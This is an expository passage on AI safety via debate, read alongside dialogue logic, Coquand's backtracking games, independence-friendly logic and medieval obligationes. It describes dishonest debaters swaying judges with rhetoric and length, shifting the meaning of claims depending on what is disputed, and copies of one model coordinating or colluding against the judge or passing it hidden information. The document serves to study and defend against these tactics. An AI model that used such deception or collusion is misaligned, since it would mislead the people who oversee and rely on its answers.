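The main benefit was that judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Accepting wrong answers is a common weakness of AI judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, about 60–65% of the mistakes made by the best three judges were of this kind. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, one independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. But they tested only five pairings, so they could not fully separate the critic's advantage from other differences between the models.

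### Judges who can be swayed

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can move human judges. In debates about four detective stories, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In the manipulated debates, one side used a logical fallacy, jargon, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. That side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others, which separated the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

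On average, the rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But a debater that learns from its wins would also tend to keep the tricks that work.

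Only 30% of the judges could say which side had used the manipulation. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This difference is harder to interpret because the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others that may have differed in difficulty.

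Length can sway AI judges too. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote much longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real mistake.

### Proposed repairs

Voudouris suggests replacing the single judge with a jury. This works if the jurors are usually right and make independent errors. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of seven is right about 71% of the time. But if the debaters find a question on which each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 29% of the time, and a larger jury would do even worse.

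Carro and colleagues found some support for juries of people. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate before giving their final answers brought no further gain. Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven made no reliable difference, and discussion helped AI judges only in mixed panels. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels combined different models with different personas, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas helped.

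Another option is to act only on confident verdicts. In Carro and colleagues' study, 61.3% of the verdicts people gave after a debate were correct, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But only 27.6% of the verdicts were that confident, and a debater who can mislead judges may also be able to make them confident.

Liu and colleagues propose borrowing checklists from the courts, so that judges have to consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide, but they did not test this. They found that judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though the first group may simply have been more careful readers. For AI judges, Elasky and colleagues recommend testing before use whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether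 the judge will check the critic's claims.

These measures may make errors rarer, but a skilled debater needs to reach only one. Hilton and Irving therefore look for ways to change the debate itself so that it still gives safe results when the judge makes a limited number of consistent errors in unknown places. They expect this to solve only part of the problem.

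## Whether a player may change an answer

Besides choosing a better judge, the designers of a debate can change the rules for the debaters. One rule determines whether a player may change an earlier answer. In Lorenzen's game, this rule separates intuitionistic from classical logic.

### "a or not a" under two sets of rules

| Move | Player | Statement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | proponent | a ∨ ¬a | states the thesis |
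| 1 | opponent | which one? | attacks move 0 |
| 2 | proponent | ¬a | answers move 1 |
| 3 | opponent | a | attacks move 2 |
| 4 | proponent | a | answers move 1 again (classical rules only) |

The intuitionistic game ends after move 3, and the proponent loses because she may not answer move 1 a second time. The classical rules allow a second answer, so she asserts *a*, which the opponent has just conceded, and wins.

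The classical rules in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy relax two structural rules, and only for the proponent:

- When several attacks are unanswered, the opponent may still answer only the latest one, but the proponent may answer any of them.
- The opponent may still answer each attack only once, but the proponent may answer it repeatedly.

Classical logic needs both changes. The proponent has to repeat an answer to win "a or not a", and she has to go back to an earlier attack to win "if not not a, then a". In the second game, the opponent grants "not not a", the proponent attacks it with "not a", and the opponent attacks that with a. The proponent can now answer the opponent's first attack with a, but only if she may ignore the more recent one. The same permission lets her end the infinite play over "if not everything fails to be P, then something is P". Once the opponent has conceded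 P(t), the proponent goes back to the first attack and gives t as her example. In Sørensen and Urzyczyn's more compact version of the classical rules, the opponent must respond to the move just made, while the proponent may respond to any earlier move by the opponent.

Lorenzen's game explains Brouwer's doubts about "a or not a" quite well, because it turns the dispute into a question of whether a debater may change her answer, but it doesn't show who is right. Felscher later tried to justify the stricter rules on independent grounds.

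In the intuitionistic game, a proponent with a winning strategy for "A or B" must be able to say which of the two she can defend, and then defend it. In the classical game, she may pick one and later switch to the other if the opponent's attack gives her what she needs to defend it.

### Learning from refutations

*A semantics of evidence for classical arithmetic* (Coquand, 1993) describes a game about numbers in which Eloise may take back a choice and even return to a position she had abandoned. Abelard must always answer her latest move, which Coquand admits is "rather unfair" to him.

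Let f be a function that assigns a whole number, 0 or more, to each of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Eloise claims that f has a smallest value, in symbols ∃x∀y (f(x) ≤ f(y)). She has a winning strategy in Hintikka's game because a smallest value exists, but she may be unable to find that value. However many values she looks up, a smaller one may come later, so no program can pick the right x for every f.

If she may change her mind, she doesn't need to know the right x. She starts with x = 0. If Abelard names a y with a smaller value of f, she takes that y as her new x. Otherwise she wins. Each change lowers the value by at least 1, and it cannot fall below 0, so she changes her mind at most f(0) times. She may win without having found the minimum, because Abelard may miss a y with a smaller value.

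She can also win the claim that f either has an upper bound or has none:

1. She begins by defending "f has no upper bound", and Abelard challenges her to exceed some number N.
2. She switches to "f has an upper bound" and names N as the bound.
3. Abelard has to name an x for which f(x) is greater than N. If he cannot, she wins.
4. If he can, she returns to her original claim and uses his x to answer his challenge.

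This strategy is the same for every f. It takes only a few moves, and at the end Eloise may not know whether f has an upper bound.

Such a victory can still be useful. In *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic*, Coquand (2026) plays Eloise's strategy for the minimum against a strategy for finding a number u with f(u) ≤ f(u + 1). The values of f begin 10, 8, 3, 27, and we can suppose the next is 0.

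| Eloise's x | The other player's check | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | f(1) = 8, less than f(0) = 10 | Eloise switches to 1 |
| 1 | f(2) = 3, less than f(1) = 8 | Eloise switches to 2 |
| 2 | f(3) = 27, more than f(2) = 3 | the other player has found u = 2 |

Eloise's last answer is wrong, because f(4) is smaller than f(2). But the other player has a correct answer to a different question, which required only a value of x that passed one particular test.

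*Interactive Realizers and Monads* (2010) describes this kind of play as learning, in which the player tries something, sees it fail and uses the experience to choose another path. *Interactive Realizability, Monads and Witness Extraction* (2013) connects it with E. Mark Gold's theory of learning in the limit. In Gold's theory, a learner may revise a guess any finite number of times and succeeds by eventually settling on a correct one, though the learner may never know that the latest guess is final.

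If both players may change their answers, it is not obvious that they will finish. According to *Game Semantics and the Geometry of Backtracking* (2015), Coquand proved that they do, first on the condition that neither returns to a value already judged wrong, and then without that restriction. The proof still assumes that each player's strategy works against an opponent who doesn't change position. Stefano Berardi added that if a debate of this kind goes on forever, exactly one of the players is responsible.

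Letting players change their answers can allow a much stronger player to win with a false claim. Coquand reports an example by Sergei Soloviev that uses the Ackermann function f, which grows extremely fast. Eloise falsely claims that some value f(x) is at least as large as every whole number. Abelard must refute each x by naming a number larger than f(x), but he can only use programs whose loops run a number of times fixed before they start. The Ackermann function eventually outgrows anything such a program can compute, so Eloise can start with x = 0 and keep replacing her answer with the next number until Abelard's reply is too small.

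A player who may try again has one strategy that beats every such Abelard, and so can win while defending a false claim. A single try would not be enough, because for any choice of x, f(x) + 1 is a fixed number, and one such Abelard always answers with it. Coquand concludes that a player with more computing power can lead a weaker one to believe something false.

### Copying moves between two boards

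A player can also avoid committing herself without taking anything back. *Semantics of Interaction* (2013) explains how to beat a chess grandmaster by logic alone. You play Black against Nigel Short and White against Garry Kasparov. You wait for Short's first move and play it against Kasparov, then play Kasparov's reply against Short, and so on. Both boards show the same game, with you as White on one and Black on the other. Unless the game is a draw, you win on one board, even if you know only how the pieces move.

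In *Is game semantics necessary?*, Blass uses a strategy of this kind to separate two meanings of "or" in linear logic, which keeps track of how many times each assumption is used. His example pairs any finite game without draws with the same game with the players' roles exchanged. Under one reading of "or", you must choose at the start which of the two to play. By Zermelo's theorem, you have a winning strategy in one of them, but finding out which may require a complete analysis of the game. Under the other reading, you play both games side by side and can win one of them by copying your opponent's moves from each game to the other.

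Blass objects to the first reading because it makes "A or not A" valid for every game. He wants a valid formula to have a simple strategy that works the same way whatever A is, such as copying. The classical proponent of "a or not a" does something similar when she gets a from the opponent while defending one half, then repeats it to defend the other half.

A spectator who saw only that you had beaten Kasparov would learn nothing about how well you play chess, or about whether White or Black has the advantage. AI debate would have the same problem if a debater could win by copying the opponent's answers.

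### Why AI debate treats a switch as defeat

Irving and colleagues do not allow a player to change an answer. In their holiday example, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. If Alice then says "Wait, no… Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was good enough to defeat Alaska. They acknowledge that this rule is unnatural in human discussions, where people learn from each other as they talk. But they are interested in the end of training, when they assume that both debaters already use the best arguments available.

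The holiday question has the same form as the claim about the minimum. Alice has to name a destination x such that no destination y is better. If the judge can compare any two destinations and Alice must keep her first answer, she is sure to win only if she names the best one. If she could change her answer as Eloise does, she could start with any destination, switch to each better one Bob suggested, and eventually win without having known the answer.

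A debater who could always recover from a bad opening answer would have little reason to give a good one. That would defeat the purpose of training, which has to reward good opening answers because users may later rely on those alone.

The ban also keeps debates short. If Alice could change her answer to Hawaii, and then to somewhere else, the debate would no longer keep to one line of argument.

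### The handwritten-digit experiment

The 2018 paper tested the effect of commitment with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only a few pixels.

Irving and colleagues first trained two judges, both convolutional networks (a common type of image classifier). One learned to recognise digits from four randomly chosen non-zero pixels, with 48.2% accuracy, and the other from six, with 59.4% accuracy. The researchers then kept the judges fixed, because training them alongside the debaters would have required knowing the truth during the debate.

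In each debate, one player had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one non-zero pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six. Neither player could lie about a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose pixels that would mislead the judge.

The debaters used Monte Carlo tree search instead of trained networks to choose their moves. This search tries many possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. Before each move, the program ran 10,000 trials, used the judge to evaluate where each one led, and played the move it had tried most often. This brought play close to the best possible against that judge.

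The game had two versions. In one, the liar announced a digit at the start, and the judge compared only that digit with the correct one. The program played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won if any of them succeeded. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers averaged three games for each lie. In the other version, the liar announced nothing and won if the judge preferred any wrong digit to the correct one.

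| Pixels | First to move | Honest side wins, lie not fixed | Honest side wins, lie fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Requiring the liar to commit to a wrong digit in advance raised the honest side's average by 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and by 14.5 points with six. Without that requirement, the liar can in effect wait until all the pixels are visible and then pick whichever wrong digit is most convincing to the judge. Choosing last is also an advantage in Hintikka's game. Moving second helped too, in every version of the pixel game.

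Even with a fixed lie, the honest side lost more than a tenth of the debates. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the players could reveal only non-zero pixels, so an honest player could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

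The experiment shows that commitment makes lying harder, but it could not measure how much commitment hurts an honest debater, because the honest player was given the correct digit and so never had a wrong answer to correct.

### Obligationes and commitment stores

Medieval logicians had strict rules for holding speakers to what they had said. In a form of disputation called *obligationes*, an opponent posited a statement, usually a false one, and the respondent agreed to defend it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*, the opponent then proposed further statements one at a time, and the respondent had to concede, deny or doubt each one.

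In the theory of the English philosopher Walter Burley, which was probably the standard one, the right response depended on what the respondent had already said. The respondent had to concede any statement that followed from it and deny any that contradicted it. He answered all other statements according to what he actually knew.

Suppose a respondent in Paris accepts "You are in Rome". The opponent proposes "You are not in Rome, or you are a bishop". This neither follows from the first statement nor contradicts it, and it is true because he is in Paris, so he concedes it. The opponent then proposes "You are a bishop". This follows from what he has accepted, so he has to concede that too. If the opponent had proposed "You are a bishop" first, he would have denied it, and then denied the "or" statement as well. His answers are consistent in both cases but depend on the order of the questions,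 so consistency is a weak sign of truth when someone else chooses the questions.

Scholars disagree about whether these disputations were games. Dutilh Novaes (2005), in *Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance*, argues that they were. The respondent loses by conceding a contradictory set of statements, and the opponent loses if the respondent stays consistent for an agreed time. Hodges and Väänänen object in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a logical game needs fixed rules, whereas the textbooks' rules were guidelines derived from good reasoning, and a teacher could discover new ones. Both views seem defensible, since Burley's rules with a time limit define a game even if the wider practice had no final list of rules.

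The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin revived the study of such rules around 1970. In his dialogues, two speakers called White and Black each have a commitment store, a public record of the statements they are committed to. Speakers become committed to what they assert, what they agree to, and what clearly follows from either, whether or not they believe it. Unlike Burley's respondent, they can withdraw a statement by declaring "no commitment" to it.

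If both speakers can keep withdrawing statements, neither can build a case on what the other has said, and the dialogue may make no progress. Recording each speaker's commitments doesn't solve this, because the opponent needs those commitments to last.

Keeping a record also takes memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes games by Pavel Pudlák in which a prosecutor tries to make a lying defendant contradict an earlier statement, but sometimes has to delete parts of the record to free memory. The prosecutor can always win with enough memory, and Pudlák studied how much is needed. Cross-examination in AI debate also tests whether a debater's answers are consistent.

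### What a ban on corrections costs

A debater who may not change an answer has to defend mistakes as well as lies. Suppose Alice correctly says there are six primes from 0 to 15. When she divides the range, she mistakenly says there are three from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15, although the correct figures are four and two. Her figures add up to six, so the judge accepts them for the moment. Bob disputes the second one, and Alice loses because she has to defend a false figure, even though her total was right.

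The PSPACE theorem is unaffected because it assumes perfect play, in which Alice never slips. But perfect play also removes much of the reason for the ban. Suppose Alice falsely says seven, and Bob always knows which figure to dispute. If she goes back and moves the error to the other half, Bob can dispute that half instead, because going back only returns her to a position she was already losing. The judge only needs to limit the number of corrections so that the debate ends. A debate of four rounds with two corrections allowed would take at most twelve rounds.

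A game by Stanislaw Ulam has a similar trade-off. One player thinks of a number, and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. The first player may lie up to a fixed number of times, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the questioner can always win by asking more questions. For 16 numbers, four questions are enough if every answer is true. If one answer may be false, the questioner can ask each question three times and go with the majority, which takes at most twelve questions.

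When debaters are imperfect, allowing corrections helps both honest and dishonest ones. An honest Alice might slip in one debate out of ten and recognise her mistake when Bob disputes it. If she may start again twice, and her slips are independent, she fails all three times in only one debate out of a thousand. But if Alice is lying and Bob catches her nine times out of ten, she escapes 10% of the time with one attempt and 27% of the time with three. If Bob has a consistent blind spot, as Soloviev's Abelard does, Alice will find it given enough attempts.

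One compromise is to let debaters correct their supporting claims but not their opening answer. Alice could then replace "three and three" with "four and two", but she could not change her total from seven to six. Training would still reward a correct opening answer, and an honest debater would not lose because of one slip in arithmetic. The number of corrections would have to stay small, since a dishonest debater could use them too.

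## What each player is allowed to know

In most of the games so far, both players see every earlier move. In Coquand's game, for example, Eloise could correct her answers because she saw how Abelard refuted them. Logicians have also studied games that hide some moves, and AI debate has a rule that works in a similar way.

### Choosing without seeing

Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu introduced independence-friendly logic in 1989. It adds a slash to the usual notation to mark what a player does not see. For example, ∀x(∃y/∀x) R(x, y) means "for every x there is a y, chosen without seeing x, such that R(x, y)". If x is a door and y a key, Eloise must pick a key without knowing which door it has to open. She is sure to win only if one key opens every door.

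In the game for ∀x(∃y/∀x)(x = y) on a structure containing only 0 and 1, Abelard chooses a number, and Eloise has to choose the same number to win, without seeing his. If she could see it, she would have four strategies: always 0, always 1, the same as Abelard, or the opposite. Choosing the same as Abelard would always win. Without seeing his number, she has only the first two strategies, and each loses to one of his choices. Abelard has no winning strategy either, because whichever number he picks, Eloise may happen to pick it too.

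The game is therefore undetermined, even though it has only two moves, so the sentence is neither true nor false in Hintikka's sense. Zermelo's theorem does not apply because Abelard's move is hidden. By contrast, "there is a y such that for every x, x = y" is false in the same structure, because Abelard sees y before he chooses x.

The law of excluded middle fails as well. If A is this sentence, Eloise has no winning strategy for either half of "A or not A".

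A single play can't show whether Eloise knew Abelard's choice. If both players choose 1, she may have seen his choice or just guessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one move can be independent of another only across many plays, because independence depends on whether she would have moved differently if Abelard had. Logicians therefore put the restriction on her strategy. Her choice of y may not depend on x, so here it has to be a constant.

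Such restrictions let the logic express things that ordinary logic cannot. One example is

∃t∀x∃z∀y(∃v/∀x)((x = y ↔ z = v) ∧ z ≠ t),

where ↔ means "exactly when". Imagine a full hotel whose manager, Eloise, claims that she can free room t by moving each guest to a different room. Abelard asks where the guest in room x will go, and she answers z. He then asks about the guest in room y, and she answers v. She loses if z is room t, if she gives two answers about the same guest, or if she sends two guests to the same room.

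If she remembers the first question when she answers the second, she can improvise and win in any hotel with at least two rooms. But if her second answer may depend only on y, she needs a single plan that gives every guest a different room and leaves t empty. Such a plan exists only if the hotel has infinitely many rooms. The sentence is therefore true exactly in infinite structures, which is not the case for any sentence of ordinary logic.

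### Random play

When neither player has a winning strategy, we can still ask how often each can expect to win. Suppose Abelard chooses 0 three times out of four in the game for x = y. Eloise can then win three quarters of the plays by always choosing 0. Abelard does better by tossing a coin, which limits her to half the plays whatever she does. If she tosses a coin too, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

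*Equilibrium semantics of languages of imperfect information* defines the value of a sentence as Eloise's expected payoff in such an equilibrium, which here is her probability of winning. The paper credits the idea to a 1986 paper by Blass and Yuri Gurevich. The sentence above has the value 1/2 on two elements and 1/n on n elements, since Eloise can only guess. Sevenster (2014) explains in *Linear Programming Tools for Analyzing Strategic Games of Independence-Friendly Logic and Applications* that a sentence has the value 1 exactly when it is true in Hintikka's sense, and 0 exactly when it is false.

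Every sentence has exactly one value in a finite structure, but in an infinite one it may have none. For example, suppose Abelard secretly picks a whole number and Eloise wins if hers is at least as large. However the players randomize their choices, at least one of them can do better by picking higher numbers, so the game has no equilibrium and the sentence has no value.

The meaning of the value is also unclear, and Sevenster writes that nobody has given it a coherent interpretation. A value of 1/n measures how often Eloise can match a hidden choice, and therefore how many elements the structure has. It does not seem to mean that the sentence is partly true or probably true. In Giles's betting game, by contrast, the numbers came from the reliability of experiments. If a yes-or-no debate had the value 1/2 whichever answer was right, the judge would learn nothing from the verdict, however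 well both sides argued.

### Passing a message to oneself

Adding an unused "there is a z" to a sentence of ordinary logic does not affect whether it is true. In a game with hidden moves, it can. Consider the sentence

∀x∃z(∃y/x)(x = y)

on the elements 0 and 1. Eloise sees x when she chooses z, but not when she chooses y. Since z does not appear in x = y, it looks irrelevant. But she can use it to record Abelard's choice:

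| Abelard's x | Eloise's z, a copy of x | Eloise's y, a copy of z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

She now wins every play, so the value of the sentence rises from 1/2 to 1. Logicians call this signalling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, von Neumann and Morgenstern illustrated it with bridge, where two partners form a single player and use their public moves to inform each other. The sentence prevents signalling only if it requires Eloise to choose y without knowing either x or z.

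Signalling depends on whether a player's strategy can use that player's own earlier moves. Hintikka let a strategy use only the opponent's moves, so Eloise cannot use z and signalling fails. Wilfrid Hodges let players use their own moves too, and called the resulting system slash logic. Many later writers call both systems independence-friendly logic, so the same sentence can be true in one paper and not in another.

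### Questioning a copy

In AI debate, a player who can see everything may use that knowledge to change what her words mean. Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI found this problem in 2019, when they tested debate with people in every role. The debaters argued about short, confusing physics problems before non-expert judges. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time. Free discussion did not work reliably, because dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. When the researchers made debaters split their claims into parts, as in the debate about primes, they discovered another trick.

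Suppose Alice claims there are five primes between 0 and 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. She lists 2, 3 and 5 if Bob disputes the first count, and 5 and 7 if he disputes the second. Each defence looks correct, and the judge sees only one because the debate follows only the part Bob disputes.

Barnes and colleagues' remedy is cross-examination. Bob may question a copy of Alice that has seen the debate only up to an earlier point, so it does not know what he has disputed since. He asks which of the two ranges includes 5, and its answer tells him what to attack:

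| The copy places 5 in | Bob disputes |
|---|---|
| the first range only | the second figure, because only 7 is left |
| the second range only | the first figure, because only 2 and 3 are left |
| both ranges | the total, because it counts 5 twice |
| different ranges when he asks again | Alice's honesty, by quoting both answers |

In this example Bob could have asked Alice what she meant before choosing what to dispute. Real arguments may contain too many vague terms to ask about them all. In one of the physics debates, about a floating block of ice with an air bubble in it, a debater argued that the water would spill over because "the iceberg" displaced more water once the air escaped. This was true of the ice alone, but the conclusion required it to be true of the ice and the air together. The honest debater found this hard to explain in a few words. Cross-examination takes place outside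 the main debate, and the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote.

A debater may also refuse to give a clear answer. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the opponent could rephrase the question and quote the evasions to the judge. They acknowledged, however, that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule.

Cross-examination limits Alice much as the slash limits Eloise. She needs one meaning of "between" that works for both figures, just as the hotel manager needs one plan for all the guests, whereas without cross-examination her meaning can depend on which figure Bob disputes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that in theory this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which also includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

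Language models, unlike people, can be copied. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* suggests running the same model several times, or deleting the earlier messages before asking the question. It also uses copies to produce random numbers that neither side controls. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part of the sum. The result is random as long as one of the numbers is random and neither copy has seen the other's number.

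### When the copy knows too much

A question, like Eloise's z, can reveal information that the rules were meant to hide. If Bob disputes the second figure before asking a copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the copy may work out why he is asking and answer "yes", which is the meaning Alice needs. Bob is safer if he asks first, because he can then choose what to dispute based on the copy's answer.

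Barnes and colleagues' version for human debaters has a similar weakness. They proposed teams of two. One partner leaves the room and later helps check whether an opponent has changed an answer. A challenge could give the returning partner information about the debate that the other team's partner does not get. They had not tested this version.

Copies of one language model may also coordinate without any message. In the game for ∃x(∃y/x)(x = y), Eloise has to choose the same element twice to win, but she may not look at her first choice when she makes the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her a simple winning strategy, "Always choose 0", which works because the rules let her plan both moves in advance. The copies have something similar to a plan, since training has given them the same habits.

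*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) measured such habits in more than 20 models. It used two sets of 14 questions, each with several possible answers, that earlier researchers had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told just to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate with an unseen partner, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family agreed considerably more often than a mixed group. More reasoning did not help. One model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the options.

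If every copy of Alice says that only the first range includes 5, she has committed herself and Bob knows what to attack. But the copies' agreement is weak evidence that she is honest. Detectives question suspects separately because liars tend to contradict each other on details they have not rehearsed, whereas two copies of a model may invent the same detail. Cross-examination catches a debater whose story changes, but Bob still has to find the mistake in a false story that stays the same.

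A copy that can predict the debate is more dangerous. In the logicians' games, a winning strategy has to work against every choice Abelard could make, so predicting his choice doesn't help. A real opponent may have habits, and a copy may know them well if both debaters run on the same network. If Bob usually disputes the second figure, the copy can choose the meaning that protects it. The logicians make a player ignorant by definition, while the designers of a debate can only remove text from a model's context and hope that the model cannot work out what was there. (Two debaters on one network might even cooperate against the judge, if the rewards made that worthwhile.)

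Hiding moves can also make training unstable. A dishonest debater wants her copies to agree with each other without being predictable to the opponent. Suppose two copies of Alice each name 0 or 1, and she wins if they name the same number and Bob fails to guess it. If they always say 0, Bob learns to guess 0. If each tosses its own coin, they agree half the time and Bob guesses right in half of those cases, so Alice wins a quarter of the time. She would do better if both copies always named the number Bob guesses less often, but then he would change his guess. If the copies have to follow the same rule and cannot share a coin toss, this game has no equilibrium. Barnes and colleagues suspected that debate with cross-examination has none either.

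The judge may learn more than the verdict requires, even if the copies learn nothing they shouldn't. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can use its choice among winning statements to give the judge information about an unrelated matter.

### When the copy knows too little

Honest debaters can fail cross-examination too. Suppose Alice says she has a particular number in mind but does not write it down. A copy of Alice that sees only the public discussion has to pick its own number, which may be different. Bob could then quote the contradiction even though Alice never meant to deceive.

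Language models have trouble keeping to a secret choice in guessing games. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which one model secretly selects one of ten numbers and must keep to it while another model tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), models that could read only the public conversation often scored near zero for consistency. Searching earlier parts of the conversation did not help, because the secret had never appeared there. A private memory, typically under 100 tokens (short pieces of text) long, made the models consistent. Keeping all of a model's private reasoning instead took about ten times as much text.

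Debaters could use private notes in the same way. Barnes and colleagues' rules for human teams already let debaters write down what they mean in notes that both sides can read but the judge cannot. If Alice records her definition of "between" when she makes her claim, an honest copy can look it up and give the same answer. The copy must not see notes she adds after Bob's attack, since she could use them to tell it which meaning she now needs.

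## What a single debate shows

The judge in an AI debate sees one play. In logic, winning one play usually does not prove that a formula is valid. The proponent can win with a ∧ (a → a), which is not valid, if the opponent asks for a → a instead of a. She can also lose with a valid formula. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example ¬a ∨ (a → a), which is valid because a → a always holds. When the opponent asks which half she will defend, she should choose a → a. The opponent then has to state a, and she wins by repeating it. If she chooses ¬a instead, the opponent states a and she loses, because she has no reply and the intuitionistic rules do not let her go back to the other half.

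In both examples, a player who could have won made a bad choice. Someone who sees only the result cannot tell whether the winner had a winning strategy or the loser had one and failed to follow it.

A single play proves something if the loser never had a choice. Abdelmeged and Lieberherr (2013), in *Crowdsourcing Formal Science using Games and Logic*, describe two such cases in Hintikka's game. A player who defends "some x is P" proves the claim by producing an object that is P, and a player who attacks "every x is P" disproves it by producing an object that is not P. In each case the winner made the only move, so the play contains the winner's entire strategy. A single play can't prove "for every number there is a larger one", because a defender who answers 7 with 8 has dealt with only one of infinitely many numbers.

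### One path through the tree

Irving and colleagues accept that the full reason for an answer is the whole tree of possible arguments, which is too large to show anyone. They argue that a single debate, which is one path through the tree, is still evidence about the whole tree if strong players chose the path. They compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player.

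The comparison is inexact because a debate is supposed to identify the better answer rather than the better debater. A much stronger debater might win with the worse answer. Self-play reduces this problem by keeping the debaters evenly matched, so the winner's advantage is more likely to come from the answer.

The debate about primes shows how much a single path leaves out. Alice claimed that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, and Bob pursued the false figure until the judge only had to test whether 15 is prime. To set out a complete case for any total, Alice would need 31 figures: the total, then one figure for each half, quarter, pair and single number. The judge would have to check 15 sums and test 16 numbers. In the debate, Alice gave only nine figures, and the judge checked four sums and tested one number. The saving grows quickly with the range:

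| Numbers in the range | Figures in the complete case | Figures in the debate | Numbers tested in the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 31 | 9 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 2,047 | 21 | 1 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 201 | 1 |

All this depends on Bob finding the error. Alice keeps the extra prime in one half of the range each time, so if Bob picks a half by tossing a coin, he follows the prime through all four rounds with a probability of only 1/16. If he picks the right half nine times out of ten, he catches her in 66% of debates with four rounds, but in only about one in 38,000 with 100 rounds.

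The judge also learns more if Alice loses than if she wins. A loss shows that she said something false, though perhaps not about the total, while a win confirms only what she said about one number.

### When good players slip

Suppose the honest debater has a winning strategy, but each of her moves has a 1% chance of being a slip that gives the liar a winning position. She gets through 20 moves without a slip with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The last column below assumes that the liar can slip too. He moves after each of her moves and, whenever he has the winning position, has the same 1% chance of giving it back.

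| Moves by the honest debater | She never slips | She wins if the liar slips as often |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 20 | 82% | 84% |
| 50 | 61% | 68% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% |

If both debaters are equally careless, a long debate approaches a coin toss. This offsets the benefit of length in the PSPACE theorem, where longer debates can settle harder questions. To get through 100 moves without a mistake 95% of the time, the honest debater could slip on only about one move in 2,000. Assuming a constant rate of slips is also optimistic, since a liar can steer the debate towards positions where mistakes are easy to make.

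Repeating a debate averages out a player's independent mistakes, as it does a judge's random errors. But if a player misunderstands the same point every time, the judge needs to see other players debate.

### Tournaments of Hintikka games

Ahmed Abdelmeged and Karl Lieberherr, computer scientists at Northeastern University, tried to use many games between unreliable players to learn which claims are true. *The Scientific Community Game* (Lieberherr and Abdelmeged, 2012) defined claims through games. In later drafts they used Hintikka's game and Karl Popper's idea that every claim should come with a description of how to refute it. They had in mind students, programmers and online volunteers, who may struggle to write a proof but can play a game about the claim.

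Abdelmeged (2014), in *Organizing Computational Problem Solving Communities via Collusion-Resistant Semantic Game Tournaments*, gives an example about lists of conditions on yes-or-no variables. The claim is that every list has a best setting of the variables, which meets at least as many conditions as any other. The game has four steps:

1. The falsifier supplies a list of conditions.
2. The verifier supplies a setting.
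3. The falsifier supplies a rival setting.
4. The organiser counts how many conditions each setting meets. The verifier wins unless the rival setting meets more.

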